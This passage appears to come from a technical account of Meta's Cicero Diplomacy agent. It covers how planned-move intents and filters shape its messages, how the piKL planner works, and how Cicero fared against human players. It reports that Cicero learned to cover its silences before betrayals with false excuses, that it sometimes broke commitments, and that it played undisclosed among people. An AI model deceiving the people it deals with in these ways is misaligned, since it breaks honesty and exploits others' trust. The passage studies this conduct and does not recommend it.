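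The test also covers only messages that mention specific orders, and many Diplomacy messages do not. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, an independent study of Cicero, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 8,878 utterances from human games. The annotators found that 4,412 of them, such as "Lemme think about your idea", had no content about moves. Cicero's training data still attaches a full set of orders to every such message. Those orders are only a forecast, and the language model presumably learns from these examples that it can be given a plan and write about something else.

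### How much the intents helped

The team compared three versions of the dialogue model. One received only the conversation, another also received information about the game (the position and past orders), and the full version received the intent as well. Each wrote messages for 126 situations from human games. Two expert players judged the unfiltered messages, marking whether each one fitted the position, fitted Cicero's plan, and was notably good by the standard of an average human player.

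| What the model received | Fits the position | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

Both judges were members of the team and had picked the 126 situations themselves for being interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which model.

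The intent most clearly improves how well messages agree with the plan. The number of messages that disagreed with it fell from 21 to nine, which is probably more than chance. The effect on quality is less certain, because the rise from 29.37% to 37.30% is a difference of only ten messages and could easily be luck. Almost all of the improvement in how well messages fit the position came from showing the model the game state.

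A model with no access to the plan still agreed with it 83% of the time. The plan can often be guessed from the position and the conversation, and a message that commits to nothing can't contradict it. The intent matters in the remaining cases, where the planner chose something a reader of the conversation would not have guessed.

Adding the intent also lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as adding the game state did. The intent model's input included the message it was labelling, so the label carries information about the words that the dialogue model then has to predict. The drop therefore shows that the dialogue model uses its intents, but it is only weak evidence that the messages are better.

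Intents did not appear to help Cicero win in simulated games. Brown and colleagues set one Cicero against six agents that only imitated people, where an equal share of the score would have been 14.3%. Cicero got 32.0%, a version with no intents or filters got 35.5%, and a version with intents but no nonsense filters got 35.8%. Against six copies of Cicero, the version with no intents or filters got 14.5%, close to an equal share.

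Brown and colleagues attributed the first result to the number of messages. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned this pattern but not its cause. They cooperated with whoever wrote to them most, and filters reduce the number of messages sent. When the team made Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. The bargaining agents had exploited their simulated partners in much the same way.

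The team never ran games against people with the intents switched off to test their effect. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, called control through intents "critical" and cited the ratings in the table. It said a model without intents would probably frustrate people, who would then stop cooperating and soon recognise it as a machine. That guess is reasonable, but the judgments on 126 situations are still the main evidence that intents improve Cicero's messages, and there is no direct evidence that intents improved its results.

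### Sixteen classifiers for nonsense

Even with intents, about one message in eight in that test did not fit the position. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so other players would probably have noticed errors at that rate. A single absurd message can lose an ally's trust, and a language model tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one bad message makes another more likely. The team dealt with this by having the model write several drafts and discarding the ones that looked wrong.

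Sixteen classifiers do most of the discarding, each trained to tell genuine human messages from damaged or machine-written ones. The team generated the bad examples automatically. They made some by swapping one place name for another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn". They made others by deleting one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a genuine reply no longer had the message it was answering.

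The most useful method was to blank out half of a human message and have a language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The result usually reads well but is often false, which is the kind of mistake a language model makes. Special versions targeted Cicero's known weaknesses. For example, Cicero miscounted units and territories by one or two, so the team trained one classifier on messages with altered numbers. Other classifiers focused on negations such as "can't" and on the explanations that follow words like "because".

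Cicero discarded a draft if any one of the 16 classifiers rated it as too likely to be nonsense. The team chose the thresholds using 1,448 messages that experts had labelled, of which 348 were nonsense. At the chosen settings the classifiers caught 90.2% of the nonsense, but they flagged 63.19% of all the messages. They therefore flagged about 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages, and nonsense still made up about 6% of what remained, down from 24%. On 362 further messages the classifiers caught only 83% of the nonsense, so the share that gets through is probably somewhat higher.

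Rejecting a good draft does little harm, because the model can write another, and at these settings it needs 2.72 attempts on average. A less obvious risk is that the filter will favour dull messages, because a detailed plan for four units can go wrong in many ways, whereas "ok" is nearly always safe. The team found that filtering reduced the median length of a message by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of 30 characters or more. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a very improbable word, reduced length and detail much more.

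### Does the draft match the plan?

A draft can make sense and still contradict the intent. To catch such drafts, Cicero uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. The model estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the draft added. Cicero discards any draft that lowers this probability by more than 0.005.

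Suppose Cicero plans to keep an army in Burgundy, and this move has a probability of 40% given the conversation so far (the numbers here are invented). A draft saying "I'm heading for Munich" might lower the probability to 5%, and the filter would block that draft. A draft about the weather would leave it at 40%.

The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators found only 20 messages that contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also discarded 24% of the other messages, or about 18 for every contradiction it caught. Because the sample contained only 20 contradictions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed the filter's choices in five further games agreed that most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions,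 but was still glad they were blocked and described much of the material as "generic waffle".

This check covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a draft can easily pass it while misstating what the partner should do, what Cicero plans for next year or what happened last year.

### Is the draft wise to send?

Honest messages can also be strategic blunders. Cicero bases its messages on the orders it intends to play, so when it plans an attack, the language model may announce it to the victim. Brown and colleagues compare this to telling an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors that one is about to play Rock.

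The value filter estimates how each of eight drafts would affect Cicero's score. For each draft, the planner predicts how the recipient would move after reading it, then calculates the expected score if Cicero plays its intended orders against those moves. A message therefore affects the expected score only if it changes what the recipient is likely to do. The planner also accounts for the recipient's own interests, so a draft that requests something foolish gains little value, because a sensible player would refuse.

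Cicero applies the filter only when the expected scores of the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. For comparison, the average player scores 0.143. The team chose these limits so that the filter would operate about 15% of the time. When it does, Cicero drops the worst three drafts and picks at random from the others.

The team chose not to simply send the draft with the highest estimated value because the estimates are noisy, and they wanted to prevent the largest blunders without restricting the conversation too much. The imitation agents show what can happen when a program searches too hard for whatever a simulated reader rewards. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts with a preference chose the kept message over the discarded one 62% of the time. This is better than chance (p < 0.05), but modest for a filter that acts only when the stakes look high.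 Whether withholding an honest message in this way amounts to concealment is part of the wider problem of Cicero's honesty.

### What the filters removed in live games

Several simple rules work alongside these models. One blocks a message of fewer than 20 characters if the previous message to that player was just as short, because dull messages lead to more of the same. Another blocks messages containing any of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model had learned from human players to talk about lives and past games that Cicero never had. Standard detectors of toxic language don't work in a game where "Why did you stab me?" is an ordinary question, so the team made its own list of insults. It started from a published list of offensive words and added phrases that it found in the human games or drew out of the model by prompting it.

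| Check | What it discards | Share of drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense classifiers | Likely errors of fact or logic | 52.78% |
| Intent correspondence | Drafts that make Cicero's planned orders look less likely | 18.78% |
| Short messages | Very short drafts at the start of a turn or after another short one | 10.0% |
| Repetition | Exact copies of a message from the same turn | 3.8% |
| Formatting and other | Links, email addresses, common names and similar | 1.1% |
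| Grounding list | Talk of things outside the game | 0.8% |
| Offensive language | Insults and rudeness | 0.3% |

The last five figures come from 1,330 drafts sampled from Cicero's first 15 official games against people. One draft can fail several checks, so the percentages overlap and can't be added to get a total. Brown and colleagues give no figure from live games for the value filter.

### What got through

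Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero still sometimes sent messages that misdescribed the game, contradicted its plans or were strategically poor. They suspect the human players didn't become suspicious because each negotiation lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes.

The team published an example of a failure from a test game. Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, then later in the conversation wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". The team member playing Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move. Several of the nonsense classifiers took the earlier conversation as input and could in principle have caught the contradiction. The intent check could not, because the contradiction concerned Italy's orders, not Cicero's.

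Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between Cicero and people and roughly measured how often Cicero's actions contradicted its messages. They used a program to look for broken commitments, where a player agrees to do something and then doesn't do it. The program flagged 53 of the 6,960 messages that people received from Cicero, or 0.76%. When the team checked a sample, only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the program had also missed some. Better filters wouldn't remove all broken commitments, because Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message. A message can match the plan when it is sent and still be false by the end of the turn.

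The filters also produced a behaviour that nobody had designed. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes it in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. He recalls that when Cicero planned to turn on another player, it drafted messages that were honest about it, the value filter rejected them all, and Cicero went silent. This does not quite match the published procedure, in which the value filter drops only three of eight drafts. Perhaps the other filters removed the remaining five, or the team's settings varied.

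On the next turn, Cicero quite often opened with an excuse like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players, who write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't keep using it on the same person. It was also false, and none of the checks was likely to stop it, because the message was fluent and normal for the situation, didn't conflict with any planned order, and probably improved Cicero's prospects. Planned moves let the designers control what Cicero says about its moves, but everything else in a message still comes from imitation.

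### Why the intents contain only moves

Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, such as ones that would make a message focus on particular moves, discuss what a third player might do, or take a certain tone. They decided against all of these because of how they built the system.

Richer intents are harder to label. The intent model could learn to infer moves because every game record contains the moves players made, but the records don't show whether a player meant to sound warm or asked a question to test somebody's loyalty. Richer intents are also harder for the planner to choose. Cicero estimates the value of a move by simulating what happens on the board, and it learned those values from games without conversation, so it can't calculate the value of a friendly tone.

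The last problem is a shortage of human examples to imitate, which Cicero already had with planned attacks. Many people have written messages while planning to support an ally, but far fewer have done so while also planning to sound apologetic and to mention Turkey. Each detail added to an intent makes matching examples rarer.

This choice leaves a large part of the conversation outside the planner's control. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts statements from online games by whether the sender is discussing moves, discussing other players, reasoning about a move or trying to build rapport. Cicero's intents cover only the moves of the two players in the conversation. Cicero does ask questions, give reasons and propose alliances, because the people it imitates did so in similar positions. But it can't plan to find out what Turkey has been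 telling Russia and then write a message for that purpose.

Players built on more recent language models can put such things into words. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test system that lets any language model play the full game, the model writes down its intents for the turn, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it will keep those agreements. It also rates each relationship on a scale from enemy to ally and updates its goals. A general-purpose model can read a note like this without millions of labelled messages, which largely removes the labelling problem. Choosing well is still hard, because a search over board moves cannot measure how much the model would gain by treating Turkey as a friend.

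## How the planner chooses the intent

Before Cicero writes to another player, its planner picks a move for Cicero and a move for that player. A good choice depends on what the six other players are about to do, and some of them may be lying about their plans. Neither self-play nor imitation works well alone here, so the Meta team built a planner that combines them.

### Why neither method is enough

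The best evidence about self-play comes from DORA, the self-play program that scored 87% over 26 two-player Diplomacy games against top human players but did poorly in games with several humans. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) put one DORA into seven-player no-press games with six copies of SearchBot, an older program that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below an equal share of 14.3%. When one SearchBot played six DORAs, it scored only 1.1%.

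DORA was therefore very strong among its own copies and slightly below average among human-like players. The team then trained a second DORA from a different random start, and each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. This is probably because a support order works only if it names exactly the move the ally makes, so two allies attacking the same region have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works if both players use it, but each training run seems to have settled on its own.

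*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a similar pattern among agents that have to work together. Agents trained without any pressure to play like humans did well with copies of themselves but poorly with a partner that imitated people. An agent trained with strong pressure to play like humans scored lower with its own copies but did not do poorly with the human-like partner.

An imitation model has learned human conventions, but other players can manipulate it. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position from the Cicero project in which an imitation model playing England gave a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave 85% to a convoy to Belgium, which suited Russia much better. The team explains that people rarely send such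 thanks unless there is an agreement. The model had learned that thanks and convoys go together, without learning that the agreement causes both.

### A penalty for straying from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the planning algorithm piKL, which Cicero uses in a modified form. It starts from an anchor policy, the imitation-learned prediction of what each player will do. Cicero's anchor policy comes from a language model that reads the board and the conversation and predicts orders. piKL then assumes that each player *i* wants a high score but also tends to behave as people usually do. In symbols, the player chooses a policy π_i to maximise

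U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score, π_−i stands for the policies of all the other players, and τ_i is the anchor policy. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π favours actions that are rare under the anchor policy. The number λ, called the anchor strength, sets how heavily the penalty counts. A very large λ results in plain imitation, while with a λ near zero, π is chosen almost entirely for its score.

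Suppose for now that each action *a* has a fixed expected score Q(*a*). The policy that maximises the utility is then

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the planner computes the right-hand side for every action and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives λ a concrete meaning. An advantage of λ points multiplies the odds of choosing an action by *e*, or about 2.7.

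For example, suppose a neighbour can either support Cicero or attack it, and attacking is worth 0.02 more to the neighbour (all numbers here are invented). The anchor policy gives each option a probability of 50% before any conversation, but gives support 80% and attack 20% after the neighbour sends a friendly message. With λ at 0.01, the advantage of 0.02 multiplies the odds of attack by *e*², or about 7.4. This raises the odds after the message from 0.25 to about 1.85, a probability of 65%.

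| Anchor strength λ | Predicted chance of attack before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.003 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The message affects the prediction only by changing the anchor policy, so it matters a great deal if the neighbour tends to follow human habits and hardly at all if the neighbour only tries to maximise its own payoff.

Attacking 65% of the time is the best compromise under the formula. Always attacking would raise the neighbour's expected score by 0.016 compared with following the anchor policy, but the penalty would also be 0.016, cancelling the gain. At 65%, the gain is 0.009 and the penalty is less than 0.005.

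### Repeating and averaging

In a real turn, Q does not stay fixed. An attack pays well if the victim is not expecting it and badly if the victim has defended, and whether the victim defends depends on how likely the attack looks. piKL therefore works in rounds. In round *t* it calculates Q for each player against the current predictions for the others, uses the formula above to get a new policy π^Δt, and mixes that into a running average:

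π^t = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) π^(*t*−1) + (1/*t*) π^Δt

The prediction is an average over the rounds so far, so after ten rounds the tenth contributes a tenth of it. Without averaging, the predictions could cycle, like two Rock-Paper-Scissors players who always switch to whatever beats the other's last choice.

Jacob and colleagues proved that players who use this method get an average modified utility almost as high as the best fixed policy in hindsight would have given them. They also proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average policies come close to an ordinary equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its policy. The second proof does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players and many shared interests.

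In experiments on no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, which puts only a small penalty on unusual play, piKL scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better.

### A mixture of player types

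A single λ does not suit every player. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiL-piKL, which replaces the single λ with a range of values. Each value represents a type of player, from one who mostly follows human habits to one who mostly pursues the score. In every round, the planner draws a type at random for each player. The agent plays with a low λ, so it can look for strong moves while still expecting human behaviour from the others.

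Diplodocus, a no-press agent built with this method, played in a test of 200 games involving 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. Its two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. The margin of error was three or four percentage points for each program, so the lead over DORA is fairly secure. A program trained simply to exploit an imitation model scored 23%, too close to Diplodocus to tell which is stronger from these games alone. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and each picked a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

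Cicero uses six types, with λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the neighbour example, averaging over these six values gives a 77% chance of attack before the friendly message and 57% after it, so Cicero would lower its estimate but still rate an attack more likely than not.

The team raised λ in positions where the likely outcomes varied widely, because people seemed less sensitive to small differences in value when the outcome was very uncertain. They also multiplied λ by ten on the first turn, so that Cicero would expect and play openings closer to the range humans play.

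### Offers that are too good to be true

Cicero relies on piKL to compare what a player has said with what that player stands to gain. It has no separate step during play that decides whether somebody is lying.

Suppose Austria promises to leave a supply centre and let Cicero take it, and the anchor policy, given this promise, assigns a 90% chance that Austria will keep it. If keeping the promise wouldn't lower Austria's score, the prediction stays at 90%. But if it would lower Austria's score by 0.05, more than a third of an average player's score, the mixture of six types lowers the prediction to about 40%. (These numbers are also invented.) The calculation depends only on how much score Austria would lose, so it lowers the prediction as much for a sincere but very generous ally as for a liar.

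Bakhtin and colleagues' article on Cicero shows how the planner responded to three different replies to the same offer. Cicero, playing France, was stuck in a fight with England and proposed that they call it off. In one version, England agreed to leave the English Channel if the French fleet withdrew. Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that England would leave, pulled its fleet back and began moving its armies away from the coast. In another, England answered that it couldn't trust France. Cicero then put the chance of an English attack at about 90%, attacked Edinburgh and kept its armies on the coast.

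In the third version, England agreed on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but left both armies where they were, because moving them would have exposed France to attack. An imitation model could easily have followed the whole proposal, since people often do what they have just discussed when the other side of a negotiation says "Yes!"

### Planning around private conversations

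Diplomacy players talk privately in pairs, so they know different things. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France cannot react to that message. But if the planner ran piKL for all seven players at once, using predictions based on all of Cicero's conversations, the simulated France would adjust its moves to a message the real France never saw.

Cicero therefore runs the algorithm separately with each of the other six players. For each pair, the anchor policy is based on the pair's conversation, the board and recent moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so Cicero keeps only 35 plausible ones for each player. It then runs 256 rounds. In each round it picks moves for the pair, fills in moves for the other five players from a fast policy that ignores conversation, and estimates the value of the resulting position.

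This produces six separate predictions, but the players' moves may be coordinated. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero can't tell which. The separate predictions might give each region a 50% chance for both players. If Cicero treated these as independent, it would expect a mismatch half the time, with France moving to one region and Germany supporting a move to the other.

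To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of moves from the separate predictions and reweights them using a policy that has learned which moves tend to go together. The weight of a combination is its probability under that policy divided by its probability if the players acted independently. In this example, each matching pair has a probability of 25% if the players are independent and nearly 50% if they coordinate, so its weight is about 2. The mismatched pairs get weights near zero.

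### Learning the value of a position

All these calculations depend on Cicero's value function, a neural network that predicts all seven players' final scores from the board and recent orders. Its input does not include the conversation.

The team had records of only about 100,000 finished games to learn from, and a game's final result is a very noisy guide to the value of a mid-game position. Self-play can produce as many games as the computers allow, but ordinary self-play would have estimated values for a style of play that people do not use, as DORA did. The team therefore used an anchor policy throughout self-play. On each turn, the program calculated a policy for all the players, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. It adjusted the value function towards the scores expected under that policy, then sampled a move and continued.

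Simulating millions of conversations would have cost far too much, so the simulated players did not talk. But talk has a large effect on which moves people make together. The team's solution was a single anchor policy for the joint move of all seven players, in a variant called CoShar piKL:

π^Δ(**a**) ∝ τ(**a**) exp(Σ_i Q_i(*a*_i)/λ)

Here **a** is the full set of moves and *a*_i is player *i*'s part of it. If a German support order and the matching French move usually appear together in human games, τ gives that combination a high probability. The self-play games therefore include the results of private agreements, even though no simulated player made one. With 35 options each, seven players have about 64 billion joint moves, so the program estimates this policy from samples.

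To measure what self-play contributed, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the value function with one trained only on human games. Cicero's score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. They also compared the joint method with the self-play method behind Diplodocus, which treats players as independent. The joint method scored higher when the six opponents coordinated their moves (55% vs. 47%) but lower when they acted independently (22% vs. 26%). Its advantage therefore depends on opponents making deals, which is a safe assumption in full Diplomacy.

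*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic idea to driving, where a policy also has to fit other people's conventions, and cites the Diplomacy agents as a precedent. The driving policy was trained on about 60 years of simulated experience, with a penalty for straying from a model built from 30 minutes of human driving. The rate of collisions that were the policy's fault fell from 2.1% without the penalty to 0.7% with it, but the car left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%). The other vehicles in this test replayed recorded human journeys and could not react, so the test measures only part of what coordination with people requires.

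Their penalty uses D_KL(τ ‖ π), the reverse of piKL's order. It grows when the policy neglects things that people often do, whereas piKL's penalty grows when the policy does things that people rarely do. Jacob and colleagues used both orders for different games and did not find the exact form critical.

### Choosing Cicero's own move

Once it has a joint prediction for the other players, Cicero picks the single move *a* that maximises

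u(*a*, π_−i) + 0.003 log τ(*a*)

This is the same utility as before, with λ set to 0.003. When a policy plays one move *a* with certainty, its KL divergence from the anchor policy τ is −log τ(*a*). The anchor policy also takes Cicero's own messages as input, so the second term favours moves that fit those messages.

It is a light penalty. Suppose the anchor policy gives 80% to the move that the conversation points to and 5% to an unexpected alternative. The alternative loses

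0.003 × log(0.80/0.05) ≈ 0.008

The value function predicts each player's share of the final score. The seven shares add up to 1, so the average is 0.143, and the penalty is about 6% of that. If a game were ending with six players on five centres and one on four, a player with five who took a centre from another player with five would raise their own score by about 0.064, nearly eight times the penalty. Cicero will stick to the expected move when the alternatives are about equally good, and will usually abandon it for a clear gain.

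The low λ also protects Cicero from tricks like Russia's false thank-you. Suppose that message left Norway with a probability of 5%, against 85% for Belgium. The planner would still favor Norway if it valued that move 0.009 higher than Belgium. With λ at 0.1, the advantage would have to be about 0.28, twice an average player's score.

### Turning moves into an intent

Cicero's part of the intent is the move it has chosen. The team had the planner choose a single move, rather than produce a range of possible moves, so that Cicero's messages and actions would agree. This also means that the planner never selects a false plan to tell someone. However, Cicero may reveal an attack, so the team added the value filter.

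The recipient's part of the intent is a plausible move that Cicero wants to persuade the recipient to make. The move must be likely under two models: piKL's prediction for the recipient, and an imitation model of the plans that people tend to discuss at that point in a conversation. A move counts as likely if it is at least a tenth as probable as the model's top choice. Among these moves, Cicero chooses the one with the highest expected score for itself.

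Suppose Cicero is England and wants to take Belgium. The planner predicts that a French army in Burgundy will hold with 50% probability, support the English attack with 20%, or leave for Marseilles with 2%. (These numbers are invented too.) A move needs at least 5% to qualify. France's departure might suit England best, but it falls below 5%, so Cicero won't ask for it. If the other two moves also pass the imitation model's test, Cicero will put the support order in the intent, even though France is more likely to hold. The language model then writes something like a request for support.

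piKL's prediction accounts for players pursuing their own score, so a move can qualify because it is good for the recipient, even if nobody has mentioned it. Cicero can therefore suggest a better move than the one the other player had in mind. The imitation model limits these suggestions to the kinds of moves people talk about, for which the language model has plenty of examples to follow. If no move passes both tests, Cicero uses the imitation model's top choice.

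The planner chooses moves only for the current turn. The imitation model fills in the part of the intent that covers later turns, based on the planned moves. The team did this to save time and because the future position was so uncertain. When Cicero discusses next spring with an ally, it describes what people in its position would probably do, and the planner has not checked whether that would be wise.

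### Replanning during the conversation

Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can respond to new offers during a turn. At the end of the turn, it carries out its latest plan.

To keep Cicero responsive in five-minute negotiations, the team took some shortcuts. If Cicero sent several messages without receiving a new one, it reused the same intent. A separate computer handled each of the six conversations, and only a new message from the player in that conversation could interrupt Cicero while it was writing. This rule meant that a message to France could be slightly out of date if Germany had just written, but without it, a steady stream of messages from other players might have prevented Cicero from ever finishing a reply.

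The team estimated how much this replanning helped by comparing Cicero's final orders with those it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anybody spoke. With its final orders, Cicero successfully coordinated an average of 2.6 supported moves per game with another player, compared with 2.1 for the earlier orders. Talking improved Cicero's coordination, but human players still coordinated better with each other, averaging 3.5.

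### What the planner cannot value

The planner models a conversation only in terms of the moves players will make this turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

Suppose Cicero has promised Russia support and now calculates that attacking Russia would gain 0.02. The value function takes the board and recent orders as input, so its estimate may reflect that attacking a neighbour tends to lead to a long war. But it cannot distinguish an attack on a player who trusted Cicero from the same attack on one who expected it, because the two cases differ only in the conversation, which it does not take as input. On the next turn, the anchor policy will take Russia's angry messages as input and may well predict retaliation. The planner can then respond to the lost trust, but it could not take that loss into account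 when it chose to attack.

The same gap affects friendly behaviour. A human player might keep a promise to their own disadvantage in 1902 to have a reliable ally in 1906, or write to a distant neighbour long before they have anything to negotiate. Cicero may imitate such behaviour, but its planner assigns no separate value to it.

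## Results against human players

In 2022 Meta entered Cicero in an online league, where it scored almost twice an equal share of the points against people who did not know they were facing a program. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games in which the players did know, and examined the messages as well as the scores.

### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, which kept a whole game under two hours. Over 72 hours of play it faced 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages.

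Cicero's mean score over 40 games was 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues compare with an average of 12.4% for its opponents. The opponents' average depends entirely on Cicero's score, because the six of them share whatever Cicero doesn't win. An equal share for each player, 14.3%, is a more informative baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Forty games is a fairly small sample, but even assuming a standard deviation of 25 points between games, the margin of error would be about eight points, so Cicero was almost certainly better than the average player in this league.

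Cicero's exact rank is less certain. Nine of the other 82 players had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game. Among the 46 who played more than once, Cicero came fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked 21 participants by the average of their best three games. That rule favors participants who play often, and only six played five or more games.

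The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that a program was playing in their game. Players couldn't see each other's usernames either. The team wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as human, and feared that players who knew about the program would treat it differently. In the team's earlier tests without conversation, some people had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. After the experiments, the team told all the participants and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player wondered in a chat afterwards whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

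### What five-minute turns hide

A person with five minutes and six possible partners has an average of less than 50 seconds for each, because they also have to study the board and enter orders. Cicero ran each of its six conversations on a separate computer with eight graphics processors, so it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds and never had to neglect one player to write to another.

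The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that writing to every player in detail is a large advantage in online Diplomacy. People tend to write at length to players they want as allies and curtly to players they are about to attack, so detailed messages make a player look like a good partner. Anonymity also helped Cicero, because players it had betrayed could not recognise it in the next game. Mowshowitz thought that an opponent who knew how Cicero worked could exploit its honesty by asking about its plans every turn. He did not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

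Mowshowitz also rated Cicero's strategy as poor, based on one sample game. One of Cicero's authors replied in the comments on his blog that expert players generally considered its tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. The league results support this view, since Cicero scored well above average even though its human opponents coordinated more supported moves with each other than with it.

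Short turns also helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer formats to be harder for agents like Cicero because players negotiate in more detail. Longer conversations would also exceed the 2,048 tokens its language model can read.

### Players who knew about the program

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and warned them that they would face a program. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Negotiations lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 turns of movement.

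Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they planned. They then marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, marked every message they received as true or false, and guessed which opponents were programs. The games produced 27,665 messages.

To compare these messages with the players' orders, the team trained a program to translate them into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what in a sentence. If Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden and then orders it to Norway, the program can detect the mismatch.

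Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But copies of Cicero held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good. The difference is probably more than luck. Final supply centre counts give a fuller comparison.

| Country | Average centres, people | Average centres, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
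| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than people with every country. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people come closest to matching it when they play countries that require careful coordination, such as Italy with its mix of fleets and armies. This is hard to judge from so few games, since people played France 14 times and England only five.

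The team used an F-score to measure how well people recognised Cicero. The score combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of programs that people found, and a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game, and people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The team concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents may be present.

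The final score is weaker evidence than it looks. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so somebody who labelled every opponent as Cicero would have scored about 0.8 (assuming the F-score measures detection of Cicero). Players may have realised during the game that most of their opponents were programs without being able to tell which ones. In the team's survey, only 29% of 42 responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs".

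### Broken commitments

The study's main measure of honesty is the rate of broken commitments, which the program flagged in all four kinds of conversation.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

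The program that flagged broken commitments made many mistakes. Experts checked about 4,800 messages, of which it had flagged 39. Twenty of the 39 were real broken commitments (a precision of 0.51), and it had missed another eight (a recall of 0.71). If it makes these errors equally often for every sender, the true rates are about 0.55% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.1% for people's messages to each other, so people would still break twice as many commitments per message.

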